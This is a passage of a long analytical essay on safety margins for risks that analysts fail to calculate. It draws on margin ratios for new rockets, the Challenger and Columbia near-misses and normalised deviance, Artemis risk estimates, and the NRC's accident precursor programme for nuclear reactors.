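the calculated risk must not exceed the limit divided by (1 + margin ratio). If the limit is 1 in 100 and the ratio is 4, the calculated risk can be at most 1 in 500. That is 0.2 percent for hazards on the analysts' list, which leaves 0.8 percent for the rest. A vehicle with a calculated risk of 1 in 200 seems to meet the limit twice over, but with this ratio its estimated total risk is 1 in 40, and it fails.

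Benjamin and colleagues chose a ratio, instead of a fixed amount for every machine, because they think reducing known risks usually reduces unknown ones too. After Columbia, for example, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the same pictures could reveal damage from tiny meteoroids.

As they acknowledge, this doesn't hold for a correction aimed narrowly at one hazard. Suppose engineers reduce a calculated risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500 by replacing a few specific parts. With a ratio of 4, the allowance for uncalculated risks falls from 4 percent to 0.8 percent, even though the engineers did nothing to reduce them. A team that wanted its project to pass could also shrink the margin by working only on the hazards its analysts had listed, or by persuading the analysts to lower their estimates.

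### How far to trust the ratios

The ratio's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the calculation it multiplies. Benjamin and colleagues apply it only where the calculated risk is consistent with results from similar systems that have both long operating experience and full-scope risk assessments. For the Shuttle, a ratio of 4 turns the 1982 estimate into something between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000, still far below the hindsight 1 in 12. The 1982 estimate would have needed a ratio of at least 80. The same ratio of 4 turns the 1983 estimate into 1 in 7, which is higher than the hindsight figure. A new industry with no comparable system to calibrate its calculations against, such as AI, cannot meet Benjamin and colleagues' condition.

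The "known" risks in these comparisons were calculated in hindsight. The Shuttle's comes from a modern model with two entries altered, so it includes what NASA learned about every other hazard over 30 years. For most of the rockets, nobody had done a risk assessment, and the known risk seems to come from extrapolating the later, slow decline in the failure rate back to the first flight. For the Soyuz family that gives 7.3 percent, against a starting risk of 72 percent from all causes, and hence the ratio of 9. But early failures can come from mistakes that engineers fully understood and had not yet prevented, so counting all early failures as unknown or underappreciated makes the ratio larger.

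The opposite error is also possible, because both Shuttle accidents came from underappreciated hazards. Benjamin and colleagues say that testing had largely removed unknown hazards before the first flight. The Shuttle's ratio of 4 therefore measures bad judgement about listed hazards. A hazard that nobody listed and that never caused a loss would be missing from both curves they compared, and so from the ratio.

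The data are thin for a table with so many conditions. Its six rows rest on four vehicles, and one row is based on a hypothetical Shuttle. In Benjamin and colleagues' 2014 version of the study, that Shuttle's managers had put safety first, while in the later version it already had the post-Columbia improvements. The ratio was about 2 in both. The conditions also varied together. Soyuz had the most time pressure and the highest initial failure rate, but it was also the earliest of the rockets, and four vehicles are too few to tell which of these mattered. The rows based on Atlas and the Shuttle differ only in time pressure, "moderate" for Atlas and "significant" for the Shuttle, yet their margins differ by a factor of two.

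Delta's designers started from an earlier rocket, Thor, which had failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues conclude in their text that Delta's total risk at the start was about equal to its known risk, which makes the margin ratio 0. But their table cites Delta's first 75 flights as the reason for a ratio of 1. They may have wanted a cautious minimum for any new system, or they may have counted the later fall in Delta's known risk, by a factor of 1.7, as though unknown hazards had caused it.

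The choice of 4 for the Shuttle is also generous. It comes from just before the Challenger accident, when the gap was widest. The table is meant for systems that have not yet flown, and Benjamin and colleagues' own figures for the first flight give a ratio of about 2.5.

Some independent evidence points to similar numbers. In data on electrical and aircraft equipment from the 1960s, the initial failure rate was up to 12 times the mature rate, and in Army data on helicopters, missiles and radar it was up to 6 times. Benjamin and colleagues halve both figures, to 6 and 3, to allow for better technology, which gives margin ratios of 5 and 2. The halving is an assumption borrowed from the Shuttle, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. They describe their ratios as indications of typical size, not prescriptions, and the evidence supports little more than that. It is reasonable to expect the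 true risk of a complicated new machine to be several times what a careful calculation gives, but the table doesn't show whether it is three times or ten.

### Forecasting from flights instead

Soon afterward, in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9* (2016), two of the same authors, Everett and Dezfuli, forecast the rocket's reliability from its flights instead of from the calculated risk. They wrote that a probability from a risk assessment "counts as scant evidence" that the true probability is the same.

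They assumed that a rocket's chance of failing on flight *T* is α × T^(−β), where α is the chance of failure on the first flight and β is how quickly the rocket improves. They first treated every value of α as equally likely and, based on other launchers, a β of about 0.45 as most likely. They then updated both on Falcon 9's record of 18 successes followed by a failure.

With β at 0.45, the risk falls to about a quarter of its starting value by flight 25 and to a tenth by flight 125. The earlier exponential curve also gives a tenth by flight 125, but it leaves 64 percent of the risk at flight 25. Hamlin found almost no improvement in the Shuttle by flight 25. So the two formulas give similar results for mature rockets but different results for young ones, where a margin matters most.

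The Falcon 9 failure involved a steel strut that held a helium bottle in place. The strut was certified to 10,000 pounds but broke under about 2,000, so on paper it had a safety factor of 5. SpaceX tested thousands of similar struts, and several failed well below their certified strength. The company stopped using them and decided to pull-test each new strut before installing it.

NASA wanted the chance of losing a crew during ascent to be no more than 1 in 1,000. If an escape system saves the crew in 85 percent of rocket failures, the rocket itself must succeed 99.3 percent of the time. Everett and Dezfuli put Falcon 9's reliability at 93.8 percent for its next flight and forecast 95 percent by the 40th. Even if the rocket never failed again, their average estimate would not reach 99.3 percent until the 129th flight. SpaceX has since flown it hundreds of times with very few failures, far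 better than the average forecast. Their model drew on the record of older rockets, which made Falcon 9 look less reliable than it proved to be. A margin ratio cannot represent overestimated risk, because its lowest value is 0.

### Artemis

In its annual report for 2014, NASA's safety advisory panel warned that the actual risk of the agency's new Moon rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), and its crew capsule, Orion, could be much higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights. The panel wanted "a healthy margin" between the two. NASA's own safety handbook already called for such a reserve, but there is little public evidence that it became a rule. Everett and Dezfuli report that companies developing vehicles to carry crews to the space station still had to show compliance in 2016 by calculating the risk, and they mention no added margin.

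NASA did not publish a risk estimate for Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. Before the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, it had estimated a 1 in 125 chance of losing Orion. In March 2026 John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said of such numbers that he was "not sure we understand what they mean in reality" (Wattles 2026, *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment*). He thought the chance of the mission not going exactly as planned was between 1 in 50 and 1 in 2.

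Honeycutt based this range on launch history. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* reports him saying that new rockets succeed on their debut about half the time, and that a crewed programme that flies regularly might expect a failure rate of about 2 percent by its second or third launch. In Benjamin and colleagues' data, only 5 of 19 rocket families failed on their debut. The failure rate over the next few launches was 28 percent, as already described, which is far above Honeycutt's 2 percent, though most of those rockets were old and carried no crew. SLS had flown only once, and Honeycutt had good reason to distrust a precise number. But without a calculated risk, analysts have nothing to multiply by a margin ratio, and outsiders cannot check afterwards whether NASA allowed enough margin.

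NASA found one underappreciated hazard before anyone was on board. Orion returned from the uncrewed Artemis I flight with chunks of its heat shield missing, and engineers took more than a year to settle on an explanation, according to Stahl (2026), in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* The capsule for Artemis II already had a similar shield. NASA kept it and changed the return path, partly because a new manufacturing process would have brought its own uncertainties. Charlie Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield expert, called the plan "crazy". Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, who served on the independent review, accepted the plan but called the shield "deviant". Both are quoted in Wattles (2026), *Artemis II’s return to Earth will test Orion’s biggest flaw*.

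The crew returned safely, and NASA (2026) reported in October that further analysis confirmed that the shield had performed as expected. That supports the engineers' explanation of the damage but is little evidence about the rest of the vehicle. Two launches without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The lunar landers will be a harder test. Both depend on refuelling in space, and SpaceX's needs it on a scale nobody has attempted. NASA's inspector general reported in March 2026 that the agency's limit for the first two landings was a 1 in 40 chance of losing the crew during operations at the Moon, and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*. If the risk that analysts miss is 4 times the risk they calculate, the calculated risk at the Moon must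 be no more than 1 in 200 to meet the limit. If it is 9 times, the calculated risk must be no more than 1 in 400.

*NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that the inspector general also found NASA was not following its "test like you fly" principle in the landers' uncrewed demonstrations. When tests omit parts of the real mission, the safety margin has to cover more unknown hazards. In February 2026 NASA added a test flight in Earth orbit before the first landing.

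## Challenger and Columbia: near-misses taken as proof of safety

The Space Shuttle came back damaged many times before each of its two fatal accidents. If near-misses like these can stand in for losses in setting a safety margin, NASA had many to learn from. Its managers instead took them as evidence that the margin was already large enough.

### The seals on the boosters

The Shuttle's solid rocket boosters were built from stacked steel cases. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with putty in front to keep hot gas away. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings. When Thiokol pressurised a case with water in 1977, the joint opened slightly, although the company's engineers had calculated that it would close.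 An engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable".

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inch, the deepest erosion found in a primary ring between two cases on any recovered booster. NASA did not discuss the erosion at any of the reviews before the next launch. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal if the first failed. NASA then waived its rule requiring a backup, but many managers still assumed that the second ring would serve as one.

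After erosion returned in February 1984, managers justified the next launch with a calculation and a laboratory test. Thiokol had calculated that gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inch. In the test, a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, about three times the pressure in the motor. NASA approved the flight, accepting that more erosion was possible.

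Managers could get almost any margin they liked from such tests, depending on which numbers they divided:

| Damage in the test | Erosion compared with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.095 inch (ring sealed) | 0.090 inch, the predicted maximum | 1.06 |
| 0.095 inch (ring sealed) | 0.053 inch, the deepest between cases | 1.8 |
| 0.125 inch (ring sealed) | 0.053 inch, the deepest between cases | 2.4 |
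| The ring's full radius (ring failed) | One-third of the radius, on a 1985 flight | 3 |

Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, cited the third ratio to the Rogers Commission as an example of a wide margin. He then agreed that the flight reviews had relied on the first ratio.

Feynman objected to calling any such ratio a safety factor. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, he argued, the design has failed rather than shown a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, so erosion meant that engineers did not understand the joint and had no grounds for assuming that erosion on the next flight would be similar.

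He also distrusted the calculation of how deep erosion could go. Engineers had fitted its formula to data on a similar material, and some of the measurements were twice the fitted value. Doubling the predicted maximum gives 0.180 inch, more than the 0.125 inch that a ring had survived.

In January 1985 a Shuttle launched with its booster joints at 53°F, the coldest launch up to then. Gas got past the first O-ring in two joints between booster segments, and heat reached a backup O-ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely but that the condition was acceptable. By the time the analysis reached NASA headquarters, it had been cut from 18 pages to a single chart that did not mention temperature.

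In April 1985, the first O-ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inch. The second ring eroded by 0.032 inch but held. Mulloy explained that the 0.090-inch erosion limit applied only if the first ring had sealed, so it did not cover the more dangerous failure, in which the first ring never seals. Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", which was supposed to block flights until engineers had resolved the problem or justified flying with it, but Mulloy waived it six times in a row.

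In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although it had not fixed the joint. The engineer who drafted the request, when asked why, replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, which Mulloy later called an error. Challenger launched on 28 January with its joints at about 31°F. A joint in the right booster leaked, and all seven crew members died.

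### What the damaged flights could have taught

The night before Challenger's launch, managers looked at the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. They left out the flights without damage. The Commission found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest.

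Stan Graves, chief engineer for the Shuttle's boosters from 1995 to 2005, is less sure that the pattern was visible. In *Creating a World Class Safety Culture* (2020), he separates two kinds of damage. A jet of gas could erode a ring that had already sealed, and temperature had no effect on that. Gas could also blow past a ring that had not sealed, which was much more dangerous. In the joints between cases, this had happened on only two flights, one at 53°F and the other at 75°F.

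Tests after the accident also showed that the putty could hold back the gas for half a second at 75°F and for 1.9 seconds at 20°F. The pressure meant to push the ring into place could therefore arrive after the joint had opened. Nobody had known this, and the depth of erosion on earlier flights could not have shown it. A near-miss can be a good reason to stop flying even if it doesn't reveal what would cause a later accident.

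### Foam

The Shuttle's external fuel tank was coated with insulating foam, and NASA's design rules prohibited it from shedding debris that could endanger the crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found photographs of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. After the first flight, engineers had to replace more than 300 of the Shuttle's heat-protection tiles. Managers gradually came to see foam damage as a maintenance problem.

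In December 1988, debris from a booster's nose cap knocked a tile off Atlantis. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander thought the heat of re-entry might otherwise have burned through.

The largest pieces of foam came from a ramp over one of the struts connecting the Shuttle to its tank. In October 2002 a piece measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches hit a booster. At the next flight review, managers heard that foam had "not yet" caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. By the 3/n rule, 112 flights without a foam disaster can only rule out a risk above about 2.7 percent per flight.

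NASA's safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that foam would not come off the same area next time. It counted only the flights since the previous known loss and treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although only the left one ever had. The Board found that the left ramp had lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with adequate pictures, or about 10 percent. NASA had missed two of these losses until the Board asked it to look again.

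NASA approved the flight and let the investigation of the October foam loss slip until after the next flight. On that flight, in January 2003, foam from the same ramp struck Columbia's wing. The Shuttle broke up during its return, and all seven crew members died.

### Normalised deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the Challenger launch. Graves defines it as people coming to treat hardware that does not meet its design intent as normal. Each time the O-rings performed worse, engineers added the new damage to their experience, so similar damage on later flights counted as familiar. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each larger deviation.

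The best evidence for the idea is that the same thing happened with two unrelated parts, 17 years apart. Feynman found a third example in the turbine blades of the main engines. NASA seems to have started from the FAA's rule, which let an engine run for only half as long as two sample engines had run without failing. Under that rule, a cracked blade counted as a failure. When blades cracked, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the earliest anyone had found a crack, and counted only a broken blade as a failure. The engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, so relaxing a rule does not always lead to disaster.

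Not everyone at NASA and Thiokol accepted the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, recalls in the Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect* that he grew more concerned when he learned of the nozzle ring that had never sealed. In July 1985 he warned his managers in writing that the company could lose a flight. Many senior people had not come to see the problem as normal, because nobody had told them about it. The chief of the astronaut office called it "the secret seal". The failure to pass on bad news explains their part in the decision better than a gradual change in standards did.

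The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also points out that NASA did stop launches, sometimes for months, over wiring faults and cracked parts that could clearly lead to losing the vehicle. Feynman had compared flying with eroded seals to Russian roulette, but the Board thought the comparison was possible only in hindsight. Flights without damage followed damaged ones, so engineers received mixed signals, and each decision seemed correct when they made it.

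Normalised deviance describes both histories well, but these two cases are poor evidence of how often it leads to an accident. Investigators looked for the pattern after the shuttles were lost, just as Sibly and Walker started from bridges that had collapsed, so cases where it did no harm are probably missing.

Graves believes a better procedure can interrupt the process. He drew up a seven-point list for every technical problem at a flight review, including whether engineers understand the physics and whether anything limits the damage. In one case, insulation in a rocket nozzle had shifted in two ground tests without affecting performance, and the design team recommended carrying on. Managers refused after seeing the problem set out against the list, and engineers redesigned the nozzle.

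### Experiments on near-misses

People outside NASA also feel safer after near-misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations learn more easily from obvious failures than from near-misses, because managers count near-misses as successes. In one of their experiments, they showed all participants the same data on failures but gave only one group a paragraph describing a near-miss, so any systematic difference between the groups' choices must come from that paragraph.

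Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, extended the work to other hazards, including a hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier (2015), *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later dangers and take more risks. Near-misses can also prompt people to act. Lock (2023), in *Near-misses*, a diving-safety article, describes the difference as whether something could have happened or almost did. A hurricane that turns away from the coast looks like good luck or even resilience, while a tree that falls beside the house looks like a warning, although chance saved the house both times.

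The two papers share authors, so the second is not an independent replication, and people in an experiment do not face the pressure of a launch schedule. The papers are also hard to apply to the Shuttle. A lucky outcome should not make people feel safer if they already know the probability of failure, but NASA did not know the probability that foam would destroy a Shuttle, so each flight provided some evidence about it.

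### What a near-miss does to an estimate

The chance of losing a Shuttle to foam is the probability that a large piece comes off during a flight multiplied by the probability that such a piece destroys the vehicle. A near-miss raises the estimate of the first probability and lowers the estimate of the second, so the estimated chance of loss can rise or fall.

Suppose two analysts both start with a total risk of 0.5 percent. The first thinks foam rarely comes off but is very dangerous when it does, and uses the priors Beta(1, 99) for foam coming off and Beta(1, 1) for the harm it does. The second thinks foam often comes off but rarely does harm, and uses Beta(10, 90) and Beta(0.05, 0.95). These priors are invented, but the flight counts in the last two rows are the Board's. Each row starts again from the priors.

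| Evidence | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% × 50% = 0.5% | 10% × 5% = 0.5% |
| One flight, one foam loss, no disaster | 2.0% × 33% = 0.66% | 10.9% × 2.5% = 0.27% |
| 71 flights, six foam losses, no disaster | 4.1% × 12.5% = 0.51% | 9.4% × 0.7% = 0.07% |
| 72 flights, seven foam losses, one disaster | 4.7% × 22% = 1.0% | 9.9% × 13% = 1.3% |

After a single near-miss, the first analyst should be more worried and the second less. If the prior for foam loss is Beta(a, b) and the prior for disaster is Beta(c, d), a near-miss multiplies the total by roughly

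(1 + 1/a) / (1 + 1/(c + d)),

provided that a + b is large. The total rises when a is smaller than c + d, which means that the analyst had less evidence about how often foam comes off than about how much harm it does. Someone who records only whether the Shuttle returned will lower the estimate after every near-miss.

Six near-misses barely changed the first analyst's estimate but made the second analyst far more confident, and their estimates then differed more than sevenfold. One disaster brought the estimates close together. The near-misses did not calibrate the estimate in this example, because how to interpret them depended on an assumption about severity that only a loss could test. The model also treats every foam loss as equally dangerous, although the pieces ranged from 1 by 3 inches to 26 by 10 inches.

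Engineers had other ways to estimate severity. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had never tested what would happen if foam from the ramp struck the front edge of a wing. Graves says the mission's managers knew the mass and speed of the piece that hit Columbia, and that a simple calculation would have put its energy at about a hundred times the amount needed to damage the wing.

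## Nuclear reactors: counting accident precursors when accidents are few

The fuel in a nuclear reactor keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down. If cooling water stops reaching it for long enough, the core melts and may release radioactive material. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, the first modern, detailed calculation of how often a core would melt. It estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

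Cores have melted too rarely for anyone to check this prediction closely, so the NRC has tried to compensate by studying near-misses. It calculates how close each one came to damaging a core, whereas NASA's managers judged their near-misses largely by whether the Shuttle came home.

### Three accidents in 15,080 reactor-years

Benjamin and colleagues count three commercial core-melt accidents by the end of 2012: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The world's reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years by then, so the rate was about 1 accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the prediction. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 per 2,000, or ten times the prediction. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the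 calculated one. The margin ratio counts only the omitted risk, so it ranges from 3 to 9.

Downer puts the number of reactors operating before Fukushima at roughly 400. At that number, the 13 years to the end of 2025 added about 5,200 reactor-years, for a total of about 20,300. No commercial core melted in those 13 years, so the rate has fallen to about 1 in 6,800 reactor-years, three times the prediction.

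Three events are weak evidence against the 1975 figure. If analysts expect λ accidents and the accidents are independent, the chance of exactly k is

e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

At the predicted rate, 15,080 reactor-years should produce 0.75 accidents. The chance of no accidents is about 47 percent, of one 35 percent, of two 13 percent, and of three or more 4 percent. By the end of 2025 the expected number was about one, and the chance of three or more had risen to 8 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate now runs from about one accident in 2,300 reactor-years to one in 33,000, which includes the predicted rate.

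The early rate of 1 in 2,000 is weaker still, because its period ends just after the second accident. If three accidents occurred at random over 20,300 reactor-years, at least two would fall in the first 4,000 about 10 percent of the time. The accident dates alone do not prove that the industry learned from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, though it may well have.

### What melted at Fukushima

Benjamin and colleagues treat Fukushima as a single accident because one event, the earthquake and its tsunami, started it. In a footnote they say that three cores' worth of fuel melted there, in two reactors and a spent fuel pool. The total is right, but the fuel that melted was in the cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3. The fuel in reactor 4's pool did not melt, though many people feared it would, and the plant's operator had removed it by the end of 2014.

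Five commercial reactors therefore melted in the three accidents. The table shows how much the choice of count matters. Each "chance" is the probability of at least that many events if the true rate were 1 in 20,000.

| What is counted | Number | Rate to 2012 | Chance | Rate to 2025 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents except Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 7,500 | 17% | 1 in 10,200 | 27% |
| All accidents | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% | 1 in 6,800 | 8% |
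| Melted reactors | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 4,100 | 0.4% |

The bottom row is weaker evidence against the prediction than it looks, because the formula assumes independent events and one tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors. Five is the right count for estimating how often a reactor melts, but judging how badly the record contradicts the 1975 calculation requires a count much closer to three.

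Other researchers' estimates vary even more. Downer cites a range from 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 3,600. At 1 in 1,300, there would have been about a dozen accidents by 2012, so that figure must be based on a much broader definition of an accident.

Reactor accidents are hard to count and to classify by cause. At Three Mile Island, the control room's instruments did not let operators diagnose the problem, a possibility the Reactor Safety Study had left out of its estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling water. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analysts did not then model. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that only Fukushima came from a known risk. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, which agrees well with the study's 1975 figure. On this reading, the calculation was sound for the hazards it covered.

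That agreement depends on how we classify a single accident. According to Downer, Fukushima's safety assessments relied on mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and about whether the backup generators would fail independently. That sounds like an underappreciated hazard, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would call it one. If so, known risks had caused no melts by 2012, and by the 3/n rule that record is compatible with any rate below about 1 in 5,000.

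### Downer's objection and the replies to it

Downer attributes the reliability of jetliners to long service by many similar aircraft, and he argues that reactors lack both. Even if all 400 reactors had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, he writes, their record would be about ten times too short to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. By the 3/n rule, 400 reactors would have to run for 150 years without a melt (60,000 reactor-years) to support a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and for 7,500 years to support 1 in a million.

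Pooling all reactors overstates the relevant experience, because reactors differ far more than airliners do. Some are cooled by pressurised water, some by boiling water, and some by gas. Each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local earthquake and flood risks. Downer concludes that nuclear regulators really do have to predict reliability from tests and models, whereas aviation regulators only appear to. The differences between reactors also limit what operators can learn from each other's failures.

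After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that those designs had little bearing on the safety of other plants. This was a reasonable point about Chernobyl, whose type of reactor could gain power as the cooling water turned to steam and lacked the containment building that surrounds most Western reactors. But Downer argues that anyone who excludes accidents at other designs must also exclude those designs' accident-free years. The top row of the table fails to do this, because it leaves out Chernobyl but counts the years that similar reactors ran safely.

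American regulators also inspect reactors and rate their performance. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of the country's 95 operating reactors received the NRC's highest performance rating. These ratings help identify badly run plants, but they don't measure how often a well-run plant will melt down. Because accidents are rare, the NRC gets more substantial evidence about that risk by analysing smaller failures, which happen every year.

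### How the NRC scores a near-miss

In 1978 a panel reviewing the Reactor Safety Study recommended what became the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, and published the programme's first major report, covering 1969 to 1979, in June 1982, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Since the recommendation came before the accident, Three Mile Island cannot be the only reason for the programme, though it may have led the NRC to act sooner.

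A precursor is a near-miss to which analysts assign a probability that it would have ended in the full accident. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes the procedure, which has four main steps:

1. NRC staff read the event reports that operators must file and set aside those with little bearing on core damage.
2. Analysts calculate a probability for the rest. If something upset the plant, such as a loss of power from the grid, they ask how likely core damage was, given that event and anything else that had failed. If an inspector or operator merely found broken equipment, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.
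3. They compare the result with a threshold, normally 1 in a million. An "important" precursor has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and a "significant" one at least 1 in 1,000.
4. Each year they count the precursors and test whether the rate has changed over the past decade.

On 24 July 2024, reactor 1 at the South Texas Project lost power from the grid. It shut down automatically, and its emergency diesel generators and backup water pumps started. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives a conditional probability of core damage, given this event, of 4 in a million.

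The NRC's computer model of a plant calculates such a number by adding up the probabilities of sequences of further failures, as NASA's analysts did for the Shuttle. In one hypothetical sequence, a plant that has lost grid power has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all its generators, a 1 in 50 chance that its steam-driven pump then fails, and a 1 in 5 chance that the crew cannot restore power in time. Multiplying these gives the sequence a probability of 1 in 250,000.

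For broken equipment, the length of the fault matters as much as its severity. At the Catawba plant in the Carolinas, a faulty part in the ventilation for a diesel generator's room counted as a fault lasting 274 days. The NRC put the added chance of core damage over that period between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. This is equivalent to raising the annual risk by between 1 in 750,000 and 1 in 75,000 while the fault lasted.

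For events that upset a plant, the NRC sets the precursor threshold at either 1 in a million or the plant's own probability of core damage after it permanently loses feedwater and the condenser, its normal means of removing heat, whichever is higher. This keeps routine shutdowns off the list, but it also excluded a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024. The fire burned for 41 minutes and cut grid power to one of the plant's safety systems. Analysts calculated a core damage probability of 6 in a million, 50% higher than at South Texas, but Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million.

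An event therefore has to be more serious for the NRC to count it as a precursor at a plant that copes badly with losing feedwater and the condenser. This rule may be a sensible way to direct analysts' time, but it makes precursor counts a poor basis for comparing plants.

### What the annual counts show

Operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts studied 24 of these events as possible precursors and found that nine qualified. An inspection added a tenth. Two of the ten results were still preliminary when Hunter published them in April 2025. Six of the ten precursors involved faults in emergency diesel generators or their supporting equipment, though one broken generator at Susquehanna counted twice because two reactors relied on it. The NRC released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

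There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Hunter found no statistically significant rise in any group of precursors and takes this to mean that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are working.

The data don't justify quite so much confidence. With about seven precursors a year, chance alone would often move the annual count between 2 and 13, so analysts could easily miss a gradual increase of a third. Hunter reports a decrease at boiling-water reactors, but that was one result among nine trend tests. If all nine groups were stable and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false trend would be 37 percent. Diesel generators are a reason for concern about a possible increase. They accounted for 16 precursors in three years, matching the worst three-year total on record, from 1990 to 1992, but the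 ten-year trend was not statistically significant.

The severity of precursors matters more than their number. Two important precursors, both losses of grid power, account for about 65 percent of the total risk from all 74. Adding up the probabilities that each precursor would lead to a melt gives a rough estimate of how many melts to expect in such a decade. If the probability for each of the two was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the total for the decade was between 0.0003 and 0.003 melts. American reactors ran for about 950 reactor-years in that time, so the rate was between 1 in 3 million and 1 in 300,000 per reactor-year.

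This is at least 45 times lower than the worldwide rate since commercial reactors began operating. Part of the gap is probably real, because American plants in 2024 had better equipment and training than many plants in 1979 or 1986. But the sum includes only events that happened during those ten years and exceeded the threshold. If a plant's main danger is a rare tsunami, its record may contain no precursors before one hits.

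### The hazard missing from the model

Analysts score a near-miss by using a model of the plant to decide what could have happened next, so the score omits whatever the model omits, as with the Shuttle's risk assessments. Suppose the South Texas model left out a common cause that, after a loss of grid power, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling both the generators and the steam-driven pump. The true probability would then be 104 in a million instead of 4, a margin ratio of 25, and the event would have qualified as an important precursor.

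A near miss preceded the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, while the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio was running at low power, a relief valve stuck open. The operators misread the condition of the cooling system and cut back the emergency water, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators made the same mistake, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak.

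An analyst who scored the Davis-Besse event with the methods of 1975 would probably have rated it too low, because those methods did not account for instruments that misled the crew. Someone who read an account of what the operators did could have seen the danger more clearly. Precursors can therefore warn of a hazard that the methods omit, but analysts may miss the warning if they look only at the score and not at the description of the event.

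Hunter reports that the past decade revealed no new ways for components to fail. But over about 950 reactor-years, the 3/n rule excludes only new failure modes that appear more often than about once in 320 reactor-years. A hazard that could melt a core once in 20,000 reactor-years could easily have gone unseen.

Precursors are better for correcting the parts of a calculation that analysts already have. Generators fail and grids go down often enough for analysts to compare the observed rates with those in their models. If generators fail twice as often as a model assumes, analysts can correct the rate without waiting for a core melt.

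### What Three Mile Island and Fukushima changed

After Three Mile Island, the industry redesigned control-room displays to give operators clearer information. Benjamin and colleagues consider this fix broadly useful because a crew that can see the state of its reactor is better prepared for many accidents, including some that nobody has listed.

Since Fukushima, designers are unlikely to put all of a plant's backup generators underground, as Downer notes, which corrects one specific mistake. The NRC went further in March 2012, a year after the accident, when it ordered American plants to prepare for losing all alternating-current power and their normal access to cooling water, whatever natural event caused the loss. Operators bought portable pumps and generators and arranged ways to connect them. The final deadline was the end of 2016, nearly six years after the accident. Japan replaced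 its nuclear regulator in 2012 and introduced new safety rules in July 2013, but no reactor restarted under those rules until August 2015.

Portable equipment is closer to a margin for unknown hazards than any change made after the bridge collapses or the Comet crashes. Engineers do not have to predict which flood or earthquake will disable the installed pumps, as long as the spare pumps survive and workers can reach and connect them. Portable equipment would help much less in an accident like Chernobyl, where the reactor's power surged before anyone could have connected a pump.

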